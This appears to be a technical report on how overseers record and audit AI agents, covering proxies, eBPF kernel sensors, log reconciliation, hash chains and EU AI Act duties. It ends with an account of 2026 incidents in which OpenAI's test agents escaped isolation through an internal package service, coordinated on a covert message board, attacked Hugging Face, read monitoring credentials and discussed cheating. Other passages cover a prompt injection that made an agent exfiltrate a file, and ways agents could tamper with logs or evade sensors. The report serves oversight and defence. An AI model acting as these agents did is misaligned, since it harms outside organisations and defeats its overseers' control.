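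Network traffic reveals much more about an agent when site names are visible. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied web research agents that visit 70 to 140 domains per query. From the domains and their timing, the researchers reconstructed prompts that, by their own measure, recovered over 73% of the original's functional and domain knowledge. They assumed that neither encrypted lookups nor Encrypted Client Hello hid the names.

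All three studies treat this kind of inference as a threat to users' privacy, but a company could use it to look for unapproved agents. ShieldNet's results suggest that it is much weaker as evidence about a single action. When Yuan and colleagues removed the decrypted content, the share of benign tools that ShieldNet flagged rose from 2.2% to 89.6%, because it misclassified ordinary encrypted traffic as stolen data. Recognising a familiar kind of activity seems much easier than telling whether it is harmful.

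### Permitted requests and shared identities

Decryption shows what a request does, but often not whether anyone authorised it. Suppose the proxy records this request, which the code host accepts:

```
DELETE https://api.codehost.example/repos/acme/billing/branches/old-tests
```

The log entry would be the same whether the developer had asked the agent to clean up old branches or the agent had deleted a colleague's unfinished work. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs the developer's instructions, any record of approval and a way to find out whose branch it was. The decrypted model traffic may contain the instructions, but the other facts are more likely to be in the harness log and the code host's records.

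The same problem affects an agent's most common request, the one to its model provider. A coding agent sends parts of the company's source code to the provider every time it reads a file and continues working. The network traffic shows confidential data going to an outside company, but this is what the employer set up the agent to do. A rule that flagged every such transfer would be useless. A narrower rule could look for passwords or customer records, but it would still have to allow for tasks that need them.

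It can also be hard to tell which agent sent a request. A company-wide proxy may receive traffic from a whole office or server cluster under one address, and several agents may use the same account at the code host. If ten agents share both, the entry for the deleted branch could refer to any of them. The way a client sets up its TLS connection can serve as a fingerprint that narrows this down. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), such fingerprints characterise the software library that opened the connection, so they could help distinguish the harness from a package manager. However, ten agents running in the same harness would normally have the same fingerprint.

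## Can observation from the operating system fill the gaps?

The file deletion in event 6 is missing from both the harness log and the proxy's log, but it still went through the operating system. An ordinary program has to make a system call to the kernel to start another program, delete a file or open a network connection. This applies to the harness and also to an install script that nobody read. A sensor in the kernel can therefore record these actions without an SDK in the program or a proxy on the network.

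### How eBPF works

Several recent sensors for agents use eBPF, a feature of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel's own code. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe the mechanism, which works roughly like this:

1. A privileged program, usually one that an administrator starts, asks the kernel to load an eBPF program.
2. A component called the verifier analyses the program first. It rejects any program that it can't show to have bounded control flow and to access only valid memory.
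3. The kernel attaches the program to a hook, such as the start of a new process, and runs it whenever that event occurs.
4. The eBPF program keeps its state in tables called maps and sends records through a buffer to an ordinary program, which does the heavier analysis.

The position of the hook affects what an entry proves. A hook at the start of a system call records an attempt, which the kernel may still refuse. Agent-Warden hooks the return instead, so it records a file read or write only if the call succeeded and moved some data.

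Kernel events don't contain the text of encrypted messages, because programs normally encrypt the text before handing it to the kernel. To capture this text, eBPF sensors use a second kind of probe, which attaches to functions in the program's encryption library, typically `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`. The probe copies outgoing text before encryption and incoming text after decryption. Unlike an intercepting proxy, it needs no certificate and doesn't alter the connection.

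### The ten events as the operating system records them

The table lists the kernel events, assuming a sensor that covers every process on the machine and records file deletions. Encryption probes on the harness would add the request in event 9 and the same model traffic that a decrypting proxy stores. They could also capture the data sent in event 5 if they covered the script's encryption library.

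| | Event | Kernel events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call to the hosted model | The harness's connection to the provider |
| 2 | Web search on the provider's servers | None |
| 3 | Harness reads a file | The path, the process and the time |
| 4 | Shell command installs a package | Each process with its command line, the files it wrote and its connections |
| 5 | Install script contacts a second host | The script's process and the address |
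| 6 | Install script deletes a file | The path, the process and the time |
| 7 | Shell command runs the tests | The test program and anything it starts |
| 8 | Shell command pushes a branch | The version-control program, its command line and its connection |
| 9 | Harness opens the pull request | The harness's connection to the code host |
| 10 | Agent reports that all tests passed | None that identifies the message |

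This is the first record with direct evidence of event 6, and it also links events 5 and 6 to a process. In these invented entries, each process has a number, and a new process also has its parent's number:

```
09:14:02  exec     pid=4180 parent=4102   sh -c "npm install example-lib@2.4.1"
09:14:02  exec     pid=4181 parent=4180   npm install example-lib@2.4.1
09:14:06  exec     pid=4197 parent=4181   node install.js
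09:14:06  connect  pid=4197               198.51.100.8:443
09:14:07  unlink   pid=4197               /home/dev/billing/local-notes.txt
```

If process 4102 is the harness, an investigator can trace the deletion (`unlink`) back through the parent process IDs to the command that the model requested.

The sensor has to hook the right system calls, though. Agent-Warden tracks reads, writes and renames but not deletions, and the papers on two other agent sensors, AgentSight and AgentLoupe, don't list deletion among the hooked calls either. An operator who cares about deleted files can check by deleting a test file and looking for the entry.

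Kernel events also give little indication of purpose. In event 3, the harness opens a project file, but it also opens its own settings and logs, and the kernel records all of these in the same way. Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon, which *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) lists among widely adopted tools, already collect kernel events for general security work. An overseer of agents also needs the link between these events and the conversation with the model.

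### AgentSight

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, presented an open-source system that makes this link. One set of probes copies the model traffic from the encryption library, and another records process starts, file access and connections. A filter in the kernel follows each new process that the agent creates and discards events from unrelated programs. AgentSight then connects the two streams with three signals:

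- Process ancestry ties the actions of child processes to the agent that started them.
- Timing ties an action to a model response that came shortly before it, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching arguments tie a file name, web address or command in the response to the same text in a later system call.

In the example, the shell command in event 4 would satisfy all three. The script's connection in event 5 comes four seconds later, and the address it connects to probably never appeared in the model's response, so only ancestry links the event to the agent. Finally, a second language model reads the combined trace and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

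Zheng and colleagues measured the added running time with Claude Code on three tasks, three runs each with and without AgentSight. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, who built a competing sensor, later measured AgentSight on similar tasks with five runs each:

| Task | Without and with AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | Added time | Added time (Bao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
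| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s and 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s and 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s and 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Both sets of measurements show an average slowdown of 2.9%. The individual figures are less reliable because the model's response time varies from run to run. With one version of Bao and colleagues' own sensor, a task finished 0.1% faster than without a sensor. Still, two groups found a small slowdown, and the second group had no reason to favor AgentSight.

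Zheng and colleagues also describe three case studies. In the first, they asked an agent to download and build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to send a system file to an outside server as if this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its task. In the second case, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and AgentSight identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked as a team, and their trace contained 3,153 events after merging. It showed agents waiting for each other and retrying because they needed the same files.

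These cases show that the joined record can explain a run, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight catches attacks or raises false alarms.

### How well kernel records reveal attacks

A later study supplies part of what is missing, although it used strace, an older tracing tool, rather than AgentSight. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with attacks such as a tampered tool or a malicious instruction in a file. For each session they kept the system calls and an application record made up of the prompt, the list of tools and the transcript. They then gave ten detectors the system calls, the application record or both.

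The scores below are averages over the ten detectors for four of the twelve kinds of attack. A score is the chance that a detector rates a random malicious session as more suspicious than a random benign one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Attack | Application record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool secretly copies credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| A tool reads credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
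| Retrieved text contains planted references | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| An attacker manipulates the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The transcript of the first attack shows neither the reading nor the copying of the credentials, so the application record does little better than guessing. The planted references change only text, so they leave no distinctive pattern of system calls. Combining the two records gave the highest score for eleven of the twelve attacks, and the difference was negligible for the twelfth.

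Detectors did worse on families of attack that were absent from their training. XGBoost, a standard method, scored 0.750 with the kernel record and 0.850 with both records. A small language model that King and colleagues trained on kernel records alone scored highest, at 0.922. The default rules of Falco, a common security tool for Linux servers, scored only 0.572, so a company that already runs Falco may not detect a misbehaving agent.

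As with ShieldNet, detectors with good scores could still raise many false alarms where attacks are rare. Detectors may also learn patterns specific to one harness. When King and colleagues tested theirs on a different agent, one detector's score fell to 0.662, largely because it relied on a count of temporary files that the Claude Code program always creates.

### Actions outside the process tree

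AgentSight follows processes descended from the agent, but an agent can also act through other processes. For example, an agent might add a task to the machine's scheduler, which is not its descendant, and the scheduler might run the task an hour later. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss this because the new process is outside the agent's process tree and the delay is far longer than half a second.

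The AgentLoupe sensor labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on through the kernel's objects. When a process writes a file, the file takes on the process's label, and a process that later opens the file takes on that label too. In one test, AgentLoupe traced a malicious scheduled task to the exchange that created it. In another, it connected two sessions through an instruction file that the first altered and the second read. AgentLoupe increased the running time of three tasks by between 4.5% and 8.0%.

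The criticism of AgentSight follows from its published design, but Bao and colleagues leave a side-by-side test of such cases to future work. They also haven't measured how often AgentLoupe's labels are wrong. Labels can spread too far and create false links, since many programs read the same files. Agent-Warden's design deliberately allows some of this risk, because it marks a parent process as influenced by its child when the child ends, whether or not any data passed between them.

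Containers, which give each workload its own set of processes, make it easier to tell which session an event came from. King and colleagues ran every session in its own container with its own tracer. In a check of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in another session's log. Separate containers don't show which model response led to an event.

### The encryption library

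An encryption probe has to find the right functions inside a program. This is easy when programs share the system's copy of the encryption library, but some, including Claude Code and Node (which runs JavaScript tools), carry their own copy inside the main program file. According to the documentation for release 1.0.29 of eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the `record` command now finds these built-in copies automatically. The same release supports containers and can export model calls in OpenTelemetry's format without any SDK in the agent.

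AgentSight still can't use eBPF to trace Cursor, a code editor with an agent. Cursor's encryption code is in a program file stripped of the names that would help to locate it, and its traffic uses a format that AgentSight doesn't interpret. AgentSight instead reads the session files that Cursor saves. It does the same for some other agents on Windows and macOS, or when it lacks administrator rights on Linux. Those files are cooperative records, with the same weaknesses as any log written by the agent's own software, so an investigator who receives an AgentSight report should ask which source it came from.

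Alibaba Cloud has a separate eBPF tool, also called AgentSight. The company's *Using AgentSight* presents it mainly as a way to measure token use and analyse an agent's run. The results of Zheng and colleagues don't apply to this tool.

### Control of the kernel

An agent with an ordinary user account can't normally remove an eBPF program, but one with administrator rights may be able to stop the sensor or change the stored records. Zheng and colleagues' claim that their approach enforces observation at "tamper-proof boundaries" is therefore too strong, and they never tested it by attacking the sensor.

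An agent running under an ordinary account may still be able to tamper with the records if the operator stores them where it can write. By default, AgentSight's `record` command saves its database in the current directory, which for a coding agent may well be the project it is editing. The database, like a harness log, should be stored somewhere the agent can't write.

An agent that gains control of the kernel defeats any sensor there. The kernel decides when the sensor's programs run and supplies the data they read, so whoever controls it can suppress an event or change its details before the sensor records it. The verifier doesn't prevent this, because it checks the sensor's programs and not the kernel that runs them. Cui and colleagues write that eBPF's safeguards "do not establish an absolute security boundary", and they assume that the kernel and the program that loads the sensor are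 trustworthy.

Containers don't solve this problem, since all containers on a Linux machine share its kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs under a hypervisor, the software that provides its virtual hardware. An agent that takes over that kernel must also break out of the virtual machine to change records kept outside it.

From outside the virtual machine, an overseer can record the network traffic that leaves it and the changes to its virtual disk. In the example, this outside record could show the connection to the second host in event 5 even if someone had removed it from the log inside. The outside record would contain less detail, because the hypervisor handles network packets and disk blocks rather than commands and files. Software outside can find a deleted file by comparing copies of the disk, but it can't easily identify which process deleted it. It is useful to combine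 the detail from sensors inside with a check from outside that still works if the kernel is compromised.

### Agents that nobody registered

All these sensors are easier to use when the operator knows which program is the agent. But an employee may, without telling anyone, run a short script that calls a model and executes its answers. *Detecting Shadow AI* tests whether a company can find such agents on Windows laptops.

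Its main argument is about what it calls behavioural twins. An agent that keeps a connection to a model provider and runs shell commands looks the same as an automation script that keeps a connection to a package index and runs the same commands. A detector based only on processes and the presence of connections must flag both or neither. Separating them requires data on which service is at the other end of the connection.

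The paper's tool, Agent Detector, gets this information from the laptop. It lists running processes and their connections, then identifies the remote services from known address ranges or the DNS cache, where Windows keeps recently looked-up site names. If a process is connected to a known model service and has started a shell, the tool reports a probable agent. It also looks for installed AI programs, their settings and local models. A typical scan took 154 milliseconds.

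The test used twelve synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, including three twins, with five runs of each. The table counts a detection if it occurred in most of the runs:

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| A script interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any process with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
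| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary package installation. Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because its makers corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results. The test also scanned each agent within seconds of its start, whereas the tool normally scans once an hour.

Detection depended heavily on when the tool scanned. Many providers share their addresses with unrelated sites, so the tool relies on names in the DNS cache to recognise them, and these expire within minutes. In a six-minute test with four such providers, 168 of 288 scans identified the connection, none of them after 295 seconds. Another agent connected only intermittently, and 15 of 40 scans at random moments found it. The tool missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that used an unlisted intermediary and one inside a Linux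 virtual machine on the laptop.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a laptop has no agents. Continuously recording process starts and name lookups should catch short-lived agents better, though *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests this without testing it. A detection shows only that an agent was probably running under a certain user's account, so the company needs another record to find out what the agent did.

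## How can two records of the same run be checked against each other?

If two observers separately record the same kind of action, an entry that appears in only one log may reveal a gap or an error in the other. On its own, a harness log can't show that an install script contacted a second host, and a proxy log can't show that a program bypassed the proxy.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that auditors test a record for occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and for completeness. Testing both requires comparing records in both directions, so Zhao recommends checking an agent's log against a record that the agent does not write, and checking that record against the log.

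*Hearsay* (2026) describes a system that compares the harness's record with a ledger kept by a process outside the harness's control. The ledger contains the requests the harness sends to the model and the replies it gets. Anything found only in the ledger is an omission from the harness's record, while *Hearsay* classes anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication or rewrite. That classification is reliable only if the harness has no other route to the model. If use of the proxy is voluntary, an entry missing from the ledger could be a real request that bypassed the proxy.

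Software should compare the two records before anyone interprets them, because giving a reader both does not replace these checks. In *Hearsay*'s tests, examiners who also received the ledger answered no better, and most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words.

### The matching procedure

The two logs must count the same thing. One tool call may send dozens of web requests or none, so a list of tool calls can't be matched directly with a list of requests. Suppose instead that the SDK opens a span for each web request the harness makes, and that the proxy decrypts and logs each request it receives. An investigator can then compare them in four steps:

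1. Normalise both logs. Convert all times to one clock, write hosts and paths in the same form, and translate old field names into new ones. Decide whether a retry or redirect counts as a separate request. If the proxy injects a credential, leave that header out, because the harness's copy won't contain it.
2. Assign each request to a run, using an identifier and the run's start and end times. Keep a separate list of requests that fit no run, or more than one.
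3. Match the entries. Pair those with the same request identifier first. For the rest, compare the destination, the time and a hash of the content, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the content does. Use each entry only once.
4. Sort the results into matched, SDK only and network only.

AgentSight joins its two streams in a similar way, by process ancestry, timing and arguments. A time window that is too wide pairs unrelated requests, and one that is too narrow separates entries that belong together, so the investigator should set the window with known test requests before looking at the disputed run. If two entries share an identifier but differ in destination or content, they don't match, and either one log is wrong or something changed the request on the way.

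Some logs contain too little detail for the content comparison. Zhao found that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard on agent authorization include the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. Two logs with only these fields could both show that an agent sent an email but not who received it.

A mismatch is a reason to look further, since most have several possible explanations:

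| Result | Innocent explanations | Worrying explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SDK only | The request failed before a connection opened; a local cache answered it; an administrator had exempted the site from the proxy | The request took another route out; the harness logged a request it never sent; someone deleted the proxy's entry |
| Network only | A child process sent it; a library retried a request within one span; sampling or a crash lost the span | Code that nobody asked for sent data; someone turned off the SDK's logging; another program used the agent's credential |
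| Matched | Both entries are right | Both repeat the same false information; the procedure paired two different requests; nobody had authorised the request |

### Who assigns the identifier

If the proxy logs the trace ID that the harness sends in a header, each logged request that carries the ID can be matched to a particular step of the run. However, the observed software chooses the ID and can omit it or send the wrong one. The agent's software can also determine the application name in the proxy's record. According to Datadog's *Tracing Proxy Services*, Datadog's SDK passes the application's name to the proxy with each request, and that name overrides any set in the proxy itself.

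An identifier that the infrastructure assigns, such as a sandbox ID or a credential unique to the run, is better evidence of which run sent a request, as long as the agent can't change or share it. It also covers requests from child processes, but it doesn't identify which step of the run sent a request.

An overseer can tell the run from the infrastructure's identifier and the step from the trace header. Requests that have the run's credential but no trace header are worth investigating, since they probably came from a child process or uninstrumented code.

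Zhao's main example, which is invented, shows why the source of an identifier matters. A firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its policy requires the authorization server to issue a permission, called a grant, for each email with an attachment. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each write a log.

The agent's log entry for one email includes a grant. The server's log shows that a user approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment three seconds before the agent's entry. The gateway logged the delivery one second after the agent's entry, with a matching attachment hash. Together, the three records show that the email met the policy.

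For a second email, the agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the server has no record of a grant for it. This one email disproves the firm's claim if the server's log is complete for the period. A third email also has no grant in any surviving record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao calls this result undecidable, since a missing entry is evidence only if the log would have contained it.

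### A numerical example

Suppose that during one long run an SDK logs 180 outbound requests and a proxy logs 200. The matching procedure pairs 171 of them:

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| In both logs | 171 |
| In the SDK log only | 180 − 171 = 9 |
| In the proxy log only | 200 − 171 = 29 |
| Seen in all | 171 + 9 + 29 = 209 |

The investigator then looks into the mismatches. Of the nine requests that appear only in the SDK log, six failed before a connection opened and two were answered from a local cache. The last is a request to the package registry that the SDK marked as successful. It may have bypassed the proxy, so the investigator should check the firewall's log or ask the registry's operators.

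Twenty-nine requests appear only in the proxy log. Kernel records show that 21 of them came from the package manager. Seven are automatic retries that the SDK had included in existing spans, and the remaining one is the install script's message to a second host, as in event 5. After the comparison, two of the 209 requests need an explanation.

It is tempting to go further and estimate how many requests both logs missed. Ecologists do something similar when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The SDK logged 171 of the proxy's 200 requests, or 85.5%. If it also logged 85.5% of all the requests, the total would be:

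180 × 200 / 171 ≈ 210.5

Since the two logs contain 209 requests between them, this suggests that both missed one or two.

The estimate is sensitive to matching errors. If clock differences had hidden five of the true matches, the formula would give 180 × 200 / 166, or about 217. A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the records are independent, meaning that the SDK is just as likely to log a request the proxy missed as one it caught.

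This assumption can fail badly, as dividing the example's requests by source shows. After excluding the eight SDK entries that never became network requests and merging the seven retries, the SDK log has 172 of the harness's own requests and the proxy log has 171, all of which match SDK entries. The estimated total is 172 × 171 / 171 = 172, which suggests that no harness request is missing from both logs. For child processes, the SDK log has no entries and the proxy log has 22, so nothing matches and the formula gives 0 × 22 / 0, which is undefined. The two logs therefore provide no estimate of how many child-process requests both missed, and the overall figure of one or two hides this by combining the groups.

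A program that avoids one record may also avoid the other. If a script reached an outside site through an internal service that neither log covers, it could send sixty requests without changing the table or the estimate of 210.5. A program written to avoid monitoring could do the same. The estimate can help an engineer judge how many entries were lost to ordinary faults, but it cannot rule out other activity.

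### When the records agree

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, survey agents that operate computer networks and cloud services. Such agents act on measurements that may be false or incomplete, for example because an attacker controls one of the devices. The survey proposes a check on whether three kinds of record are consistent:

Consistent = 1 if d(metrics, traces, logs) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

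Here *d* measures how much the three records disagree, for example by the largest difference between any two on a common scale. The threshold *δ* is the most disagreement the operator will tolerate. The operator sets it using clean data before testing the check against an attacker, so the attack can't influence it. If *d* exceeds *δ*, the system should seek more confirmation or give the agent less freedom to act.

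Bilal and colleagues propose this check but report no trial of it. They also warn that "correlated sensors may agree and still be wrong". In the example, an SDK and a proxy might both rely on the harness for a sub-agent's ID. If the harness assigned the wrong ID, both logs would show the same wrong sub-agent.

An experiment with *CrossCheck* (2026), a system that validates the data used to control large networks, shows the same difficulty. To simulate lost data, its developers set some traffic counters to zero. These errors were harder to repair than random ones because the counters at both ends of a link could agree on zero. CrossCheck still tolerated up to 30% zeroed counters without raising false alarms. But a large network has many overlapping counts that can help correct a mistake, whereas an agent's run may have only two logs.

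### Hash chains and signatures

Matching also assumes that nobody has altered either log since the run. Hash chains can reveal such changes. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, each log entry has a sequence number, the hash of the entry before it and its own hash. The system computes the entry's own hash from the previous hash, the sequence number and the entry's content. With invented and shortened values, two entries might look like this:

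```
n=57  previous=a41c  POST stats.second-host.example/collect  hash=9e07
n=58  previous=9e07  POST api.codehost.example/.../pulls     hash=52bd
```

If someone changes the host in entry 57, the content no longer produces the hash `9e07`. If they also recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the one stored in entry 58, so they would have to recalculate every later entry as well. A person with full control of the database can do this and produce a consistent chain with a false history. To expose the change, an auditor needs a copy of one of the original hashes from somewhere that person can't alter, such as storage that refuses deletions or a public append-only log.

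*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that if the organisation being audited also runs the append-only log, auditors still have to trust that organisation. *Hearsay* uses a public service to timestamp the latest row of its ledger, which provides outside evidence of what the ledger contained at that time.

A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry. The writer signs the entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades signed logs highest, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected ones. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

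A company can use a hash chain and still delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* computes its hashes from digests (fingerprints) of the content rather than from the stored text, so it can later erase the text, add an entry about the erasure and still verify the whole chain. An investigator could no longer read what the agent sent, but could still confirm that each decision was made and what its outcome was.

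None of these methods shows that every action was recorded. An action that never reaches the log gets no sequence number, so it leaves no gap in the chain. A harness that holds its own signing key can also sign a false entry, and the signature will be valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system that stores hashes of agent logs on a blockchain, states that completeness is not one of its goals. Vendors who offer a signed log as proof of everything an agent did are therefore claiming too much.

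### Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, tested how far a protected record can help settle who caused an accident. Their system is meant for factories and warehouses where AI agents command robots and the robot's maker, the software supplier and the operator may blame one another.

Every agent signs its messages to other agents. Each message includes its intended effect and the hashes of the earlier messages it acts on. A recorder stores the messages with delivery receipts. At regular intervals, it combines their hashes into a single value, signs that value and links it to the previous one. The operator, the insurer and the regulator can each keep a copy of this value, so none of them can rewrite the record unnoticed. The hashes inside the messages also help reveal deletions, because a later message may include the hash of a deleted one.

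After an accident, Audita takes the messages leading up to it and discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest sets of remaining causes, and reruns the events without each supposed cause to confirm that the accident would not have happened. If either of two commands alone would have caused the harm, Audita assigns each a responsibility of one half. A command that an agent should have sent but didn't, such as an order to stop, can also count as a cause. Separately, Audita checks whether each agent broke a duty that the operator declared in advance.

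Du and Chen scored the verdicts by their distance from the true responsibilities, so zero is perfect. They attacked the signed record and an unsigned copy with the same forged messages. The forgeries did not change the verdict from the signed record. With the unsigned copy, the error rose to 0.365 and the method blamed an innocent agent in all 450 trials. In another 450 trials they deleted messages, which signatures can't prevent. Audita flagged every deletion and gave a range of possible responsibility instead of a single number, and the range always contained the true value.

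All this depends on agents influencing one another only through the recorded channel. To measure what happens when they don't, Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel. By their measure, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible to the audit, although Audita never assigned too much responsibility to anyone in 1,200 trials. Du and Chen claim in their introduction that signing and sealing make completeness "cryptographically checkable", but this holds only for messages that left a citation or a receipt, and a private exchange between two agents leaves neither.

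The evidence also comes from simulated robots and from language models solving school mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, Audita's error was 0.159 without access to the correct answers, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. Some of this advantage depends on rerunning events exactly, which an operator can do with an open model on its own server but not normally with a hosted one. On 184 existing logs that could not be rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, while three kinds of language-model judge were right between 41.3% and 51.1% of the time. An employer with a hosted coding agent could adopt the signed messages, but would probably assign blame less accurately.

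### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the AI Act, systems classed as high-risk must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its release. Article 12 lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include details such as the time of each use and the people who verified the results.

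Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to monitor the system's operation according to its instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must also keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places a similar duty on the system's provider.

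These duties do not apply yet, although Du and Chen write that the obligation to record events "is in force". The Act as a whole is in force, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the timetable in July. Its recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products under EU safety law. They were originally due to apply to the first group in August 2026.

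Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of stand-alone high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants could therefore count as high-risk, while one that only updates software packages usually would not.

Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 requires a recorder independent of the system or a comparison of the log with a second record, and neither mentions signatures or hash chains. Under the present wording, a single log that the harness writes through an SDK could satisfy Article 12 if it contains the relevant events, even though the harness is part of the system being monitored. Later standards may add detail.

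The retention rule has a similar limit. It applies to logs that the AI system generates, which may not include logs from a separate company proxy. If the company deletes its proxy logs after thirty days and keeps the harness log for six months, an investigator who arrives in the third month will have no proxy logs to check the harness log against.

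## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about each kind of record?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By early August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed that agents in their tests had also targeted real organisations. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, good evidence of the behaviour existed for weeks before anyone assembled it.

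### What OpenAI's controls were meant to record

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure their full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work and relied on isolation to contain the agents. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists the risks its network controls were supposed to address: uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions".

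They did block direct connections to the internet, including an agent's attempt on 9 July. But the agents needed software packages, which they got from Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Artifactory could contact outside sites, and the agents exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, a case of transitive egress.

Attribution was also weak because, until early July, many workloads used the same Artifactory credential, so the credential on a request didn't show which agent had sent it. The agents also used this credential to leave notes for each other in Artifactory, which gradually became a message board. The credential already gave them enough access to do this without exploiting anything, so a monitor that looked only for forbidden requests would have been unlikely to flag the notes.

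### Three alerts

The first note appeared on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which record the team was reading or whom it told. The leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board in early July, so The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* overstates how far the knowledge had spread when it says the company "knew in late May".

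OpenAI's infrastructure monitoring then raised three alerts:

| Date | What the monitoring detected | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems | Let the run continue |
| 5 July | A problem at Artifactory, which had failed under heavy agent traffic | Someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | Rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaws and removed the shared credential from new workloads |
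| 19 July | Unusual identity-related requests linked to Artifactory | The requests came from an ExploitGym run, and the next day's evidence pointed to Hugging Face | Stopped the runs and then blocked the test entirely |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI both missed warnings and failed to act on them. The June alert is an example of failing to act. The monitoring tool detected the activity, and responders traced it to the right test and found the message board. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop. A more detailed log would probably not have changed that decision, since the staff already had the main facts.

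Responders acted on 5 July, but they treated the problem mainly as a compromised service. They repaired Artifactory, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again and had started a new message board. If the responders had recognised that cooperation between agents was itself a problem, they might have waited longer before restarting the tests.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert during those days. OpenAI began its investigation because of the alert of 19 July, which came from agents' actions against its own infrastructure. OpenAI says those actions played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

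The monitoring system came under threat that day when agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. This happened at 14:43 UTC, after the alert arrived at 12:03 and before responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to alter any records.

### Reasoning that nobody was monitoring

OpenAI also had a record of the agents' reasoning, the text that a model writes as it works through a task. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this record in August. They found that agents openly discussed how to cheat on the test and recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

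OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but had directed it mainly at employees' use of coding agents rather than at research workloads such as ExploitGym, where the evidence was. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from past training and found that agents had increasingly probed their environments when the expected tools failed, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. An earlier review might have shown this tendency before the model took the test.

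OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible because the agents' reasoning was so explicit, but OpenAI doesn't publish the test behind it or the monitor's false-alarm rate. OpenAI also refined its methods for finding this kind of behaviour after it knew what had happened.

Even if the estimate is right, the page would have come around 10 July, almost two weeks after the June alert. It might have been more persuasive than that alert, since reasoning can show intent in a way that network scanning can't, but someone would still have had to stop the test.

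### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

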